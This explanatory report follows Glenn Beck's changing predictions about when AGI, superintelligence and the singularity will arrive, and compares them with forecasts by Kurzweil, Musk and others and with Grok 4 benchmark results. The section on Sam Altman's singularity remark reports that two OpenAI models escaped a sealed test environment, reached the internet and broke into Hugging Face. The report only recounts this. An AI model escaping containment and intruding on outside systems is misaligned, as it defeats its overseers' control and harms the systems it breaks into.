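# Glenn Beck's predictions about when AGI and superintelligence will arrive

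## What did Beck say about AI's arrival before ChatGPT?

Glenn Beck is an American conservative radio host and author, and a co-founder of Blaze Media, which runs the news site TheBlaze and the video service BlazeTV. His radio program attracts "millions of listeners on 450 stations nationwide", according to *Glenn Beck's "The American Story" to Air as Fourth of July Special* (2026), a press release from its syndicator, Premiere Networks. Since at least 2008 he has been telling that audience that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. Until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, most of the dates he gave came from other people, chiefly the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

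Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any intellectual task a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far surpasses the best humans in every intellectual field. An AI might go from AGI to ASI through recursive self-improvement, in which it improves its own design and each new version is better at designing the next.

"Singularity" has several meanings. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Kurzweil uses it for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, while other writers use it for the moment when machines start designing better machines. Beck has used it in both of these senses and, more recently, to mean a point of no return.

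### The record

Beck's radio show ran for three hours every weekday in the late 2010s, and the written records of it vary in quality. The best are the program's own transcripts, which carry the warning "rush transcript that may contain errors", as in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*. One transcript from January 2018 has Beck reading aloud about the first advanced AI "out of the book", where the author must have written "box". But the transcripts preserve his wording, including hedges such as "maybe" and "we don't know". Articles by Blaze staff are weaker evidence because the staff paraphrase him, add their own material and write the headlines. Columns also appear under his name, and they are more polished than what he says on air.

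The website glennbeck.com also runs recent articles underneath old ones. A 2025 column in which Beck forecasts upheaval within 18 months appears below *Technology Rescues People From Poverty*, a transcript from 1 November 2017. Anyone searching that page for a prediction could easily misdate the forecast to 2017.

### Kurzweil's dates

In the same 2025 column, Beck writes that he has been sounding the alarm for thirty years, which is hard to confirm. *Interesting Intriguing Interview* (2008), a blog post a viewer wrote the next morning, describes Beck's first interview with Kurzweil, which aired on CNN Headline News on 30 May 2008. It reports that Beck told the audience he had been trying to book Kurzweil for ten years, which would date his interest to about 1998.

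The viewer noted no date for AGI but did record an example of Kurzweil's method applied to solar power. In that example, solar power doubles every two years and is seven doublings short of being the world's dominant energy source. The viewer didn't calculate a date, but these figures imply that solar would become dominant in fourteen years, in 2022, which did not happen.

Kurzweil reasons about AI in the same way. In a June 2024 radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he described plotting how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He uses a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The figure was 0.000007 in 1939 and had since reached 135 billion. Kurzweil called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase. His two figures actually give about 19 quadrillion, but either increase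 implies a doubling roughly every year and a half over eight decades.

He then estimates that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second. If that figure, like the rest of the graph, is per dollar, it was a little under three doublings away in 2024. Three doublings take a little over four years, which puts the date close to 2029, the year he first named in 1999.

The graph records the price of hardware. To predict AGI from it, Kurzweil also has to assume that a trillion is the right figure for a human mind and that somebody will know what to run on the machine, and the price curve gives no evidence about either assumption.

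Kurzweil's other date, 2045, is for the singularity. He expects machines to match people by 2029 and keep improving, overtaking people before 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold by merging" with machines. That level of intelligence is far beyond what most people would already call superhuman.

Beck published the 2045 date in 2012, in the last chapter of his book *Cowards*. A member of LessWrong, a web forum where AI is a major topic, posted the text as *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*. The chapter is better informed than some forum members expected, given Beck's reputation. It distinguishes Kurzweil's singularity from the "older, more precise" idea of an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement, and reports other people's predictions. Justin Rattner, Intel's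 chief technology officer, expected some kind of singularity by 2048. The AI researcher Richard Sutton expected an intelligence explosion around the middle of the century, while the philosopher David Chalmers gave even odds of one by 2100. People at a 2009 AI conference tended to give even odds by 2045.

Beck commits to much less than any of them. He writes that there is "absolutely no question" that the world of 2030 will be a very different place, which is a safe prediction for any year eighteen years away.

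He also vouches for Kurzweil's record, reporting that of 147 predictions for 2009, 78 percent were entirely correct and another 8 percent roughly correct. The total of 86 percent matches the score Kurzweil gave himself in 2010. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. It is unclear how much of the chapter Beck wrote, since one commenter on the forum pointed out that he openly uses ghostwriters.

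Kurzweil appeared with Beck again on 20 November 2012, this time on Beck's own network. TheBlaze's staff write-up, *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012), lists both of Kurzweil's dates, 2029 for machines that match human intelligence and 2045 for the singularity. Beck seems not to have disputed either. According to the write-up, he said that more of Kurzweil's predictions came true each time the two met.

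Beck worried about where it would lead. *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (Danaylov, 2012) transcribes some of the sharper exchanges, in which Beck asks Kurzweil how he differs from a eugenicist of the 1930s and tells him, "I am both celebrating and despise you".

Beck remembers one more conversation. In a much later broadcast that TheBlaze wrote up, he recalled asking Kurzweil "back in 2011" how anybody could build a competitor to Google if Google's AI watched every keystroke and finished the idea first. This was probably the 2012 interview with the wrong year attached. *Two interviews on future possibilities* (2025), a listing of Kurzweil's appearances with Beck, has May 2008 and November 2012 and nothing in between. (It also places the 2008 interview on the Blaze rather than CNN, so it is not flawless.)

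The topic also fits 2012, when Beck told Kurzweil that he avoided Google because "I am helping you create artificial intelligence if I use Google." Beck said on his show that the two of them met every five years or so, which fits 2008 and 2012 and makes a 2011 meeting unlikely, though they could have talked privately. The uncertainty doesn't affect Beck's timeline, because the recollection includes no date for AGI.

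Over the next two years he repeated the theme but said little new about dates. On 17 January 2013 he asked viewers to picture life "35 years from now", about 2048, with brains connected directly to the internet. According to TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013), he said the singularity would come when machines became the designers and were smarter than humans. That description is closer to the intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's merger.

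Beck was sometimes more urgent. *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013) quotes him telling people that what they were about to see would overwhelm them "in just the next few years", though he didn't tie this to any particular level of AI. *Expert explains the ethical dangers of using technology to alter human nature* (2013) paraphrases his February 2013 claim that fast-moving technology and its ethics were the biggest issue of the next ten years.

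By 2014 he was annoyed with people who would not take the subject seriously. He had interviewed Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and was frustrated that Schmidt and a colleague kept discounting Kurzweil's theories. When television interviewers passed over Elon Musk's worries about AI that June, Beck responded, "Stop dismissing it," in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014).

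### From Musk's warning to "any time now"

Musk also prompted Beck's next comments on AI. On 15 July 2017, Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization’*). Beck discussed the remark on his radio program two days later. According to TheBlaze's *How do we train artificial intelligence when society has no moral foundation?* (2017), he argued that AI "will not think like us" and that a society unsure of right and wrong would struggle to teach AI the difference. The article gives no date for AGI.

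Beck appeared on another Blaze show the same day. The staff summary of that show, TheBlaze's *Artificial intelligence is our ‘biggest risk’ and must be regulated now* (2017), does include a forecast that as much as 20 percent of all jobs could disappear in five to ten years. The forecast follows a sentence about Beck's worries over robots, but the staff do not attribute it to him or anyone else, so it would be rash to count it as his.

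On 1 November 2017, Beck gave a figure that is certainly his own. He was reading aloud from a piece by a writer at Mauldin Economics, a financial publisher, who expected more technological change in the next twenty years than in the last hundred. Beck interrupted to say "I contend in the next ten", which moves the deadline from 2037 to 2027. The forecast is about technology in general, and it is hard to prove wrong because there is no agreed way to measure a century's worth of change. It does show that he adjusts other people's numbers toward earlier dates. TheBlaze's staff summary of the segment, *Technology rescues people from poverty*, includes the twenty-year figure but omits Beck's ten.

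Beck made his boldest early statement on 15 January 2018, while reading to his co-host, Stu Burguiere, from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. He paused to describe AGI as having the capacity of a human brain and ASI as "a thousand times your brain power" (*‘Our Final Invention’ Warns That Artificial Intelligence Could End Human Life*, 2018). He said the leap from AI to AGI "is any time now" and the leap from AGI to ASI "is a matter of hours", and credited neither claim to anyone. Read literally, "any time now" puts AGI well before Kurzweil's 2029, but it is too vague to give a specific year.

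### Fifteen hours or fifteen years

Four months later Beck was more careful. On 4 May 2018 he went through predictions Kurzweil had made at the TED conference on his program, and objected to the roughly fifteen years Kurzweil leaves between human-level AI and the singularity. TheBlaze's *Beck weighs in on Google futurist's stunning prediction* (2018) quotes him as saying there are "others that say it could be 15 hours ... we don't know."

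This doesn't change Kurzweil's date for AGI. If AGI arrives in 2029 and the rest takes fifteen hours, ASI also arrives in 2029, more than a decade before 2045. Fifteen years would be long enough to study the first human-level systems, argue about them and pass laws, but with fifteen hours, any precautions would have to be in place before AGI exists. In *Plan B for Strong AI* (2020), the historian Michael Bess similarly distinguishes a "hard takeoff", which is swift and ruptures history, from a "soft takeoff", which is slow and leads to fairly stable machines.

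The two intervals are based on different kinds of growth. In the scenario Beck had read out in January, a program rewrites itself every few minutes and gains 3 percent each time. At that rate, it takes about 234 rewrites to become a thousand times more intelligent. Barrat's machine does this in two days, or one rewrite every twelve minutes. Doing it in fifteen hours would take one rewrite every four minutes. Kurzweil's curve depends on better and cheaper hardware. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or fifteen years at a year and a half each.

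The disagreement is over whether an AI can keep getting smarter by editing its own code, without waiting for new chips or slow experiments, and whether the two-hundredth 3 percent improvement is as easy to find as the first. Barrat's story assumes that it is. Beck gave no argument about this in either broadcast, though in May he said that nobody knew.

His objection also rests partly on a misreading. The Blaze staff listed 2045 as the year when AI "will surpass human intelligence", and fifteen hours is a large correction to that claim. But Kurzweil actually expects machines to far surpass people some time after 2029, and 2045 is his date for the billionfold merger. He and Beck's unnamed "others" still disagree widely, but partly over what the word "singularity" means.

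Beck published *Addicted to Outrage* that September. The reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Addicted to Outrage* (2018) complains of alarmism and calls the robot takeover "a particular concern" of the book. TheBlaze's *Book review* (2018) mentions the threat of an increasingly digitized world. Neither reviewer reports a date for AGI or ASI.

Beck may have been less sure in private than he was on the air in January 2018. On The Glenn Beck Program in early 2025, he reminded the technology analyst Jeff Brown of a conversation from about five years earlier. He summed up their view at the time as "maybe we would get to AGI", with ASI "some day" after that.

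## How have his dates moved since 2023?

Beck began 2023 with no year of his own for AGI. In *Dark Future*, published that year, he describes AGI and ASI as the kind of AI people see in science fiction films and writes that they "do not exist — and boy am I glad about that". Part of the book ran online as Blaze Media's *Artificial Intelligence in the Age of Disruption*, where the only timeframe he gives is for jobs. He writes that narrow AI is starting to push people out of work and that this trend "will increase rapidly over the next decade", or until about 2033. ChatGPT had clearly impressed him. He asked it to describe itself "in the style of Glenn Beck" and put three lightly edited paragraphs of the result in the book, telling readers the source only afterward.

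### "In the next five years"

By the end of November, Beck was predicting AGI or ASI within five years. OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within a week. Reports then emerged that staff researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q* ("Q-star"), which might lead to AGI. Beck discussed the story with Burguiere in The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama*. He said some people think AGI or ASI will never arrive, but he thought it was "around the corner", adding, "I think we're in the next five years, from seeing this."

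Five years from then is late November 2028. "This" could mean AGI or ASI, since Beck had just mentioned both, but it probably means AGI, because the news that prompted the remark was about AGI. He may not have seen much need to separate them, having said in 2018 that ASI would follow AGI within hours. He had also just recalled Kurzweil's dates, slightly wrongly, as 2030 for AGI and 2050 for ASI. Beck's own date was a year or two earlier than the one he remembered for AGI and more than twenty years earlier than the one for ASI.

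This seems to be the only time since ChatGPT's release that Beck has said how many years away AGI or ASI is. His later deadlines are for other things, such as AI agents, self-improving AI or a general upheaval.

### The event horizon

In early 2025 Beck began using an image from Elon Musk, who had posted on X that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity". A black hole's event horizon is the boundary past which nothing can get out, and the singularity is at the center, where the known laws of physics fail. A ship at the horizon has not reached the singularity, but it will if it crosses the horizon.

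In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, Beck said the event horizon of a black hole is "right at the lip", just before a ship's crew want to turn around and find they can't. He said Musk defines the singularity as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence, and Beck took that to mean the progression from AGI to ASI.

Beck returned to Musk's post in an interview with Jeff Brown on The Glenn Beck Program, titled *Is This The Future of "AI Agents" in 2025?*, and said that AGI and ASI now looked to be "upon us". The transcript is undated, but Beck mentions that the attorney general, Pam Bondi, is supposed to release the Epstein client list that day, which points to 27 February 2025 and would make the "Sunday" of Musk's post 23 February.

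A few minutes later, Beck said he had spent the weekend with Grok 3, the latest model from Musk's company xAI, and called it the smartest person he had ever met. He said some developers want ASI because they "want to meet a God", but added that "we're not even close to there yet". This contradicted his earlier remark that ASI was upon us, so it is hard to infer a date from the conversation. Brown predicted AGI by 2026 at the latest, and Beck neither adopted nor disputed that date.

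Beck was more specific about work. He said AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a hotel, would "become reality this year". He also said people who didn't start using AI would be "left in the dust" within 36 months, and maybe within 18.

In about March 2025, in a column that now appears below the 2017 transcript on glennbeck.com, Beck wrote that AI had crossed the event horizon and that the next 18 months "will change everything". Musk had said only that we were on the event horizon. The 18 months ended in about September 2026. Beck didn't say what AI would be able to do by then, so it is difficult to say what would have made the forecast wrong.

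Beck looks further ahead in another 2025 column, *Glenn: Stargate’s dark truth*, about Stargate, a huge data center project involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Recalling his old warnings about centralized power, runaway technology and the loss of liberty, he writes, "I said the real showdown would arrive by 2030." He is forecasting a political struggle, which could happen with or without AGI. He describes AGI only as "on the horizon".

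In June 2026, Blaze staff made this more precise, writing that Beck had warned for years that AGI would upend society by 2030. The year probably comes from Kurzweil, whose prediction of 2029 Beck had rounded to 2030 in the Q* broadcast.

### Six months, a year, eighteen months

Beck made his most testable forecast in late May 2025, in the broadcast about AI "rebelling" against its creators. That transcript is undated too, but the staff write-up, Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns of AI's 'quiet detonation'* (2025), came out on 2 June. Beck had been watching a talk by Eric Schmidt and told listeners that machines would soon be improving themselves "without us". He then gave his own estimate for recursive self-improvement: "I think that's six months to a year away, maximum." The latest date this allows is late May 2026.

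Beck softened the prediction before the broadcast ended. According to The Glenn Beck Program's transcript, he later said that this "could happen within the next 12 months", and a few sentences after that, "it's beginning to happen". The first version can be proven wrong, but "could" fits any outcome, and the last statement describes the present. Beck was also describing machines that work "without us", so engineers using AI to write code for the next AI would not fulfill the prediction.

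If self-improvement leads to ASI as fast as Beck thinks, this forecast seems to imply ASI by about mid-2026. He didn't draw that conclusion, and six weeks later he still placed AI in the first of his three stages, narrow AI.

Beck was responding to Grok 4, which xAI unveiled on 9 July 2025. Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025) quotes him as calling the model "maybe one of the last steps to AGI" and saying that once "you hit AGI, the road to ASI could be overnight". He also said, "this is the last year that we have before things get really weird." He did not define "weird", and "the last year" could mean the twelve months to July 2026 or the rest of 2025.

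The three stages don't fit his claim that Grok 4 surpassed PhD-level scholars "in all fields" either, since a machine that could do that would be far beyond narrow AI. The mismatch may come from his staff's paraphrase, which says that narrow AI is "where we are currently at". But Beck himself put existing AI in the same category in 2023, when he said it could "do one thing really well" and gave answering questions from the internet as an example.

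Four days after the Blaze Media article came out, it entered the record of a hearing held on 16 July 2025 by the House Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Federal Government Surveillance. The official record, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Exploitation* (2025), lists it as a submission from the subcommittee's chair, Andy Biggs of Arizona. According to the committee's notice, the hearing was about AI-enabled crime, including fraud, identity theft and child exploitation, rather than when AGI would arrive. Biggs's opening statement kept to that subject. The submission shows that someone in Congress had read Beck's warning, but not that the subcommittee examined the forecast or agreed with it.

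Later in July, after OpenAI released its own agent, Beck discussed digital assistants again. According to Blaze Media's *Your digital butler is coming*, he expected them to be part of life for "just about everyone" in roughly a year. He compared them to the iPhone, which he said everybody had within 18 months, and thought it might take ten years to learn their real effect.

The last forecasts of 2025 come from Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), published on 29 December. It reports that the world would look "vastly different" in 18 months and that agents would be "a standard technology" by Christmas 2026. Both quoted phrases are the staff's wording. The article quotes Beck at length on other points, so he may have put these two forecasts less neatly on air.

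| When | Wording | What he predicts | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2023 | "in the next five years" | AGI, or possibly ASI | Late November 2028 |
| About 27 February 2025 | "will become reality this year" | AI agents | End of 2025 |
| About 27 February 2025 | "within 36 months. Maybe as fast as 18 months" | Workers who ignore AI fall behind | August 2026 to February 2028 |
| About March 2025 | The next 18 months "will change everything" | General upheaval | About September 2026 |
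| 2025 | "the real showdown would arrive by 2030" | A struggle over power, technology and liberty | 2030 |
| Late May 2025 | "six months to a year away, maximum" | Recursive self-improvement | Late November 2025 to late May 2026 |
| 12 July 2025 | "the last year that we have before things get really weird" | Unspecified | End of 2025 or July 2026 |
| Late July 2025 | "In roughly a year" (staff) | Agents for almost everyone | About July 2026 |
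| 29 December 2025 | "By Christmas 2026" (staff) | Agents as a standard technology | 25 December 2026 |
| 29 December 2025 | "In just 18 months’ time" (staff) | A vastly different world | End of June 2027 |
| 4 August 2026 | "We are there" | The singularity, as a point of no return | None |

Beck kept pushing back his date for agents. In February 2025 it was the end of that year, in July it was summer 2026, and in December it was Christmas 2026. Each date was ten to twelve months away when he gave it. In his defense, he also went from predicting that agents would exist to predicting that almost everyone would have one, and a product can reach those stages at different times.

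Beck's 18-month window for the upheaval moved in the same way. Counting from March 2025, it ended in September 2026, and counting from that December, it ends in June 2027. If the upheaval had been on schedule, he should have told people in December that they had nine months left.

His five-year estimate has stayed put, mostly because he hasn't repeated it. In December 2026 it still had almost two years to run.

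### Did he say that AGI is here?

For the first half of 2026, Beck spoke of AGI as still to come. After Musk said on a podcast that he expected it that year, Beck responded, "We have got to prepare for this," but gave no date of his own (Blaze Media, *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026*, 2026).

On 30 May the same was true of ASI. In an interview with fellow Blaze host Allie Beth Stuckey, he compared it to an alien life form and said nobody would ever control it. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck: Today’s tech could make Hitler look like a rookie* (2026) also reports that he passed on a prediction from an unnamed source in the technology world that, as ASI gets closer, governments will step in and say, "Stop, not allowed."

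Three days later the site ran a story with a headline in which Beck warns that "AGI is already here". The claim comes from Marc Andreessen, the investor who co-created an early web browser. He had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the latest chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had quietly crossed the threshold and now outperformed top human experts in many domains. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) reports that Beck considers this claim "critical information", but never quotes him agreeing with it. His quoted words are about how fast AI is coming, what it will do to experts, and whether people will still be able to think for themselves. He may well have endorsed the claim somewhere in the broadcast, but the article is not evidence that he did.

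The August statement is definitely Beck's. On 25 July 2026 Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and said he had been waiting for it his whole life. According to *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong about the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an expert's view that the breach doesn't prove the singularity has begun.

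Beck took Altman at his word. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026) quotes him explaining that the singularity means being "past the point of return" of a black hole, with no way to reverse the engines. "We are there," he said. "So now what do we do?" (The headline adds that nobody is talking about it. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) had come out eight days before.)

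### A higher bar for AGI

Beck's definition of AGI has become stricter. In 2018 he used the term to mean the capacity of a human brain. In the Q* broadcast he tied it to learning, saying that people who have learned how to learn "can learn anything we want" and "That's AGI." Burguiere added that a machine would learn much faster, picking up French in seconds. In December 2025 Beck said of AGI that "it can do everything a human can do, and it's the best at it", and in March 2026 he described it as "smarter at everything than any human is".

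A bright student meets the first of these standards without being the best at anything, while no human has ever met the last one. The AI Andreessen describes wouldn't meet it either, because it outperforms top experts in many domains but they still do better in others.

Beck's earlier and later definitions of AGI overlap. In 2023 he also called AGI "a person, at the highest level" and read out OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to surpass humans at most economically valuable work. An undated Blaze Media article, in which he recalls asking Kurzweil about Google, still uses the learning definition, though in the staff's words.

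A higher bar for AGI should, if anything, make its predicted date later. It also narrows the gap between AGI and ASI, which Beck has described in much the same way since 2018, as a thousand or thousands of times smarter than a person. If AGI already beats every human at everything, it beats every AI researcher at designing AI, so it is easier to believe that ASI could follow overnight. Under the 2023 definition, AGI might first need time to learn how to design AI.

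### A lower bar for the singularity

Beck's use of "singularity" has moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 his program still used the word in a sense close to Kurzweil's, a merger with machines. In Blaze Media's summary, ASI triggers the singularity by improving itself faster than anyone can follow, and people must then merge with machines or be left behind. By that account, the singularity cannot begin until ASI exists.

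In August 2026 Beck said that we had reached the singularity, by which he meant that there was no turning back. In the black hole image, the point of no return is the event horizon, and the singularity is at the center. Beck had kept the two apart when he explained Musk's post the year before. He had also written in March 2025 that AI had crossed the event horizon and that there was no turning back, so his 2026 statement adds no new forecast. It sounds like news because people have long associated the word "singularity" with Kurzweil's date of 2045. The change of meaning is enough to explain Beck's new date, because the event horizon is reached before the center, even if no machine is going to arrive any sooner.

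It also makes the claim harder to check. It is easier to test whether a machine can do everything a human can than to judge whether a society could still turn back, which depends on what governments and companies are able and willing to do. Beck's statements conflict on whether turning back is possible. In May he relayed the view that governments would forbid ASI as it got closer, which assumes that they still could. In August, right after saying that there was no turning back, he advised towns to refuse data centers or bargain hard over them. Perhaps he thinks that AI in general is now irreversible while ASI can still be stopped, but he did not say so.

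Altman has not used these terms consistently either. He used the event horizon image in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", which said that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He made clear that he did not yet mean fully automated self-improvement (Fortune, 2025). Thirteen months later he said that we were in the singularity. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that we were "on the eve of the singularity" and called for limits on the speed and extent of self-improvement. Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that "singularity" has no agreed, measurable threshold.

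Altman can move from "in" to "on the eve of" because he has never committed to one meaning. Beck would find that harder, since someone who has passed a point of no return can't approach it again. By then, though, Beck was already going back to talking about AI's arrival as something still to come. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* (2026), from 4 October, he compares AI to the Tower of Babel and warns that "something's now being built" that will give people abilities they have not earned, but he doesn't say when it will be finished.

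## Whose forecasts does he rely on, and does he report them accurately?

Beck usually gets the dates in other people's forecasts about right. He is more likely to leave out their qualifications, especially when he cites Elon Musk.

### Kurzweil and Brown

In November 2023, Beck misremembered Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 as 2030 and 2050. The error made Kurzweil sound more cautious than he is.

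Kurzweil has worked for Google and sells books about the future. His job at Google can't explain his 2029 forecast, because he made it in 1999, before the company hired him in 2012, and has kept to it since.

In The Glenn Beck Program's transcript of the February 2025 interview, Jeff Brown recalls that when he and Beck spoke in 2019, industry experts expected AGI in 2035 or 2040. He had said "no later than 2028" and had since revised that to 2026. He didn't define AGI, so people may disagree about whether he was right when the deadline passes on 31 December 2026.

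The 2028 forecast is hard to confirm. Blaze Media's *Tech predictions for 2020* (2020) accompanies a podcast released on 2 January 2020, which is probably the conversation Brown had in mind. The article lists his predictions of self-driving cars, wireless surgery and cryptocurrencies, but gives no date for AGI. Unless the recording includes one, the forecast rests on Brown's memory.

According to the same article, Brown edited a newsletter called The Bleeding Edge and was chief technology analyst at Bonner & Partners, a publisher of investment newsletters. He was paid to tell investors which technologies were about to take off. Beck introduced him in 2025 as a "friend of the program" and didn't mention newsletters. The sponsors Beck read out during the interview sold phone plans and a supplement for dog food, but that doesn't show whether Brown or his publishers have advertised on the program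 at other times.

Beck also told listeners that Brown had been "spot-on". As an example, he said Brown had predicted a couple of years earlier that people would be using AI agents by the end of 2025. The Glenn Beck Program's *How Long Until We CAN'T Live Without AI?* (2023) partly supports this. It reports Brown's prediction that a "personalized digital assistant" would become the new smartphone, perhaps before long, but gives no year. Beck also called the prediction correct too early, with ten months of 2025 still to go. By that December, his own program was forecasting that agents would be standard a year later.

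### Musk's record

Musk has given several dates for when AI will surpass humans. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and that things would then get "unstable or weird". In May 2022 he posted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. He later said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025. In mid-January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* noted that this had not happened. By then Musk was predicting AGI in 2026.

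Musk has already missed two of those deadlines. The 2026 deadline is a few weeks away, and the 2029 one is three years away. He has also put the chance that Grok 5 will achieve AGI at about 10 percent, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI in 2026 unless he thought a competitor would build it.

In July 2025, the month Musk's five years ended, Beck warned that things were about to get "really weird." The timing may be a coincidence, but Beck was talking about Musk's newest product at the time.

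### Did Grok 4 score "100% on any test"?

Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that Musk called Grok 4 "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" at its launch. Beck overstated this claim when he said that Grok 4 surpassed PhD-level scholars in all fields, because he left out "almost" and replaced graduate students with more advanced scholars.

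Blaze Media also quotes him as saying that Grok 4 scored "100% on any test for any field — mathematics, physics, engineering, you name it". This is false, but it may be based on claims about the model's performance on easier tests. According to Beebom's *Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records*, a version called Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several AI agents on the same problem, got every question right on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Musk also claimed that the model could get perfect SAT scores and near-perfect results in every subject on the GRE, the graduate entrance exam (Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*). But xAI's own announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), includes much lower scores on harder tests.

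| Test | What it covers | Version | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | High-school competition math | Heavy | 100% | Beebom |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Both | 87.5–88.9% | Beebom |
| USAMO 2025 | Olympiad proofs | Heavy | 61.9% | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | Expert knowledge in over 100 subjects | Heavy | 50.7% | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | The same | Standard, no tools | 25.4% | Scientific American |
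| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | Standard | 15.9% | xAI |

These were excellent results for July 2025, and several were records, but they were still far from 100 percent in every field.

The Blaze article contains a score that contradicts Beck's claim. It reports that Grok 4 got 16.2 percent on "the ARC-AGI benchmark", which it describes as a test of how close an AI is to AGI, and gives this score as Beck's reason for expecting things to get weird within the year. The score is from the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. Grok 4 scored about 68 percent on the easier first version, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The test's makers published a score of 15.9 percent for the second version, a trivial difference, and The Decoder's launch report, *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI’s new AI model*, gives both figures.

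*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The team tested the puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people could solve. People succeeded in about three quarters of their attempts at the final set.

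So Grok 4 did far worse than ordinary people on a test that needs no expert knowledge, which makes its score strange evidence that AGI is near. The trend in scores was better evidence, and if Beck meant that AI was improving quickly, he was right. In mid-May 2025, the best AI score that Chollet and colleagues listed was 3 percent, and they treat anything under 5 percent as noise. Claude Opus 4 then scored 8.6 percent, and Grok 4 nearly doubled that. By December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had verified a score of 37.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

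The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't treat a score on its test as a percentage of the way to AGI. It looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and designs a new test as machines catch up. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the gap between AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target". The third version of the test gives test-takers small games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026.

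A high score can also be misleading if a model has trained on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that AI companies have trained their models on huge numbers of them, deliberately or not. Part of its evidence is that a Gemini 3 model correctly used the test's numerical color code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the test.

Beck got the dates roughly right when he passed on Musk's forecasts for Grok 4, but he again dropped the hedges. According to Scientific American, Musk suggested that the system may discover new technologies by the end of 2025 and possibly "new physics" by the end of 2026. In the Blaze version, Grok 4 "will" drive breakthroughs in materials within six months and "uncover new physical laws" by 2027. "These are not fantasies," Beck said. "This is Grok 4." He also shortened Musk's description of the speed of AI's progress from "in some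 ways a little terrifying" to "terrifying".

### Schmidt and Ellison

Beck's account of Eric Schmidt's 2025 TED talk is harder to assess because he switches between Schmidt's claims and his own with little warning. In the transcript of The Glenn Beck Program, he says Schmidt called the AI revolution "underhyped" and said America needs another 90 gigawatts of power within three to five years. Beck equates this to 90 nuclear power plants, which is right if each produces about a gigawatt. He also says Schmidt argued that people should unplug AIs that start talking to each other in a language nobody understands, and that a country six months behind China in superintelligence might see no option but to bomb the data center. The line about AI outwriting Shakespeare and outnegotiating Donald Trump seems to be Beck's own, since he introduces it with "put this in context".

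Beck attributes to Schmidt only the claim that self-improvement is coming "soon, very soon". The deadline of a year at most is Beck's own, and he offered no evidence for it. A listener could easily have credited it to Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade and would be expected to know.

At the end of the broadcast, Beck played a clip of Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, so listeners heard Ellison's exact words. Ellison said that AGI would come "much sooner than anticipated" and that ASI would follow in the not too distant future, but he gave no year for either. Oracle is a partner in Stargate and has a large financial stake in demand for AI.

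Ellison then quoted his "dear friend Elon Musk", who had said he was not looking forward to being a house cat to ASI. Brown had also called Musk's comment about the event horizon "absolutely spot-on". Beck's listeners heard three men agree that AGI was close, but their forecasts were not independent.

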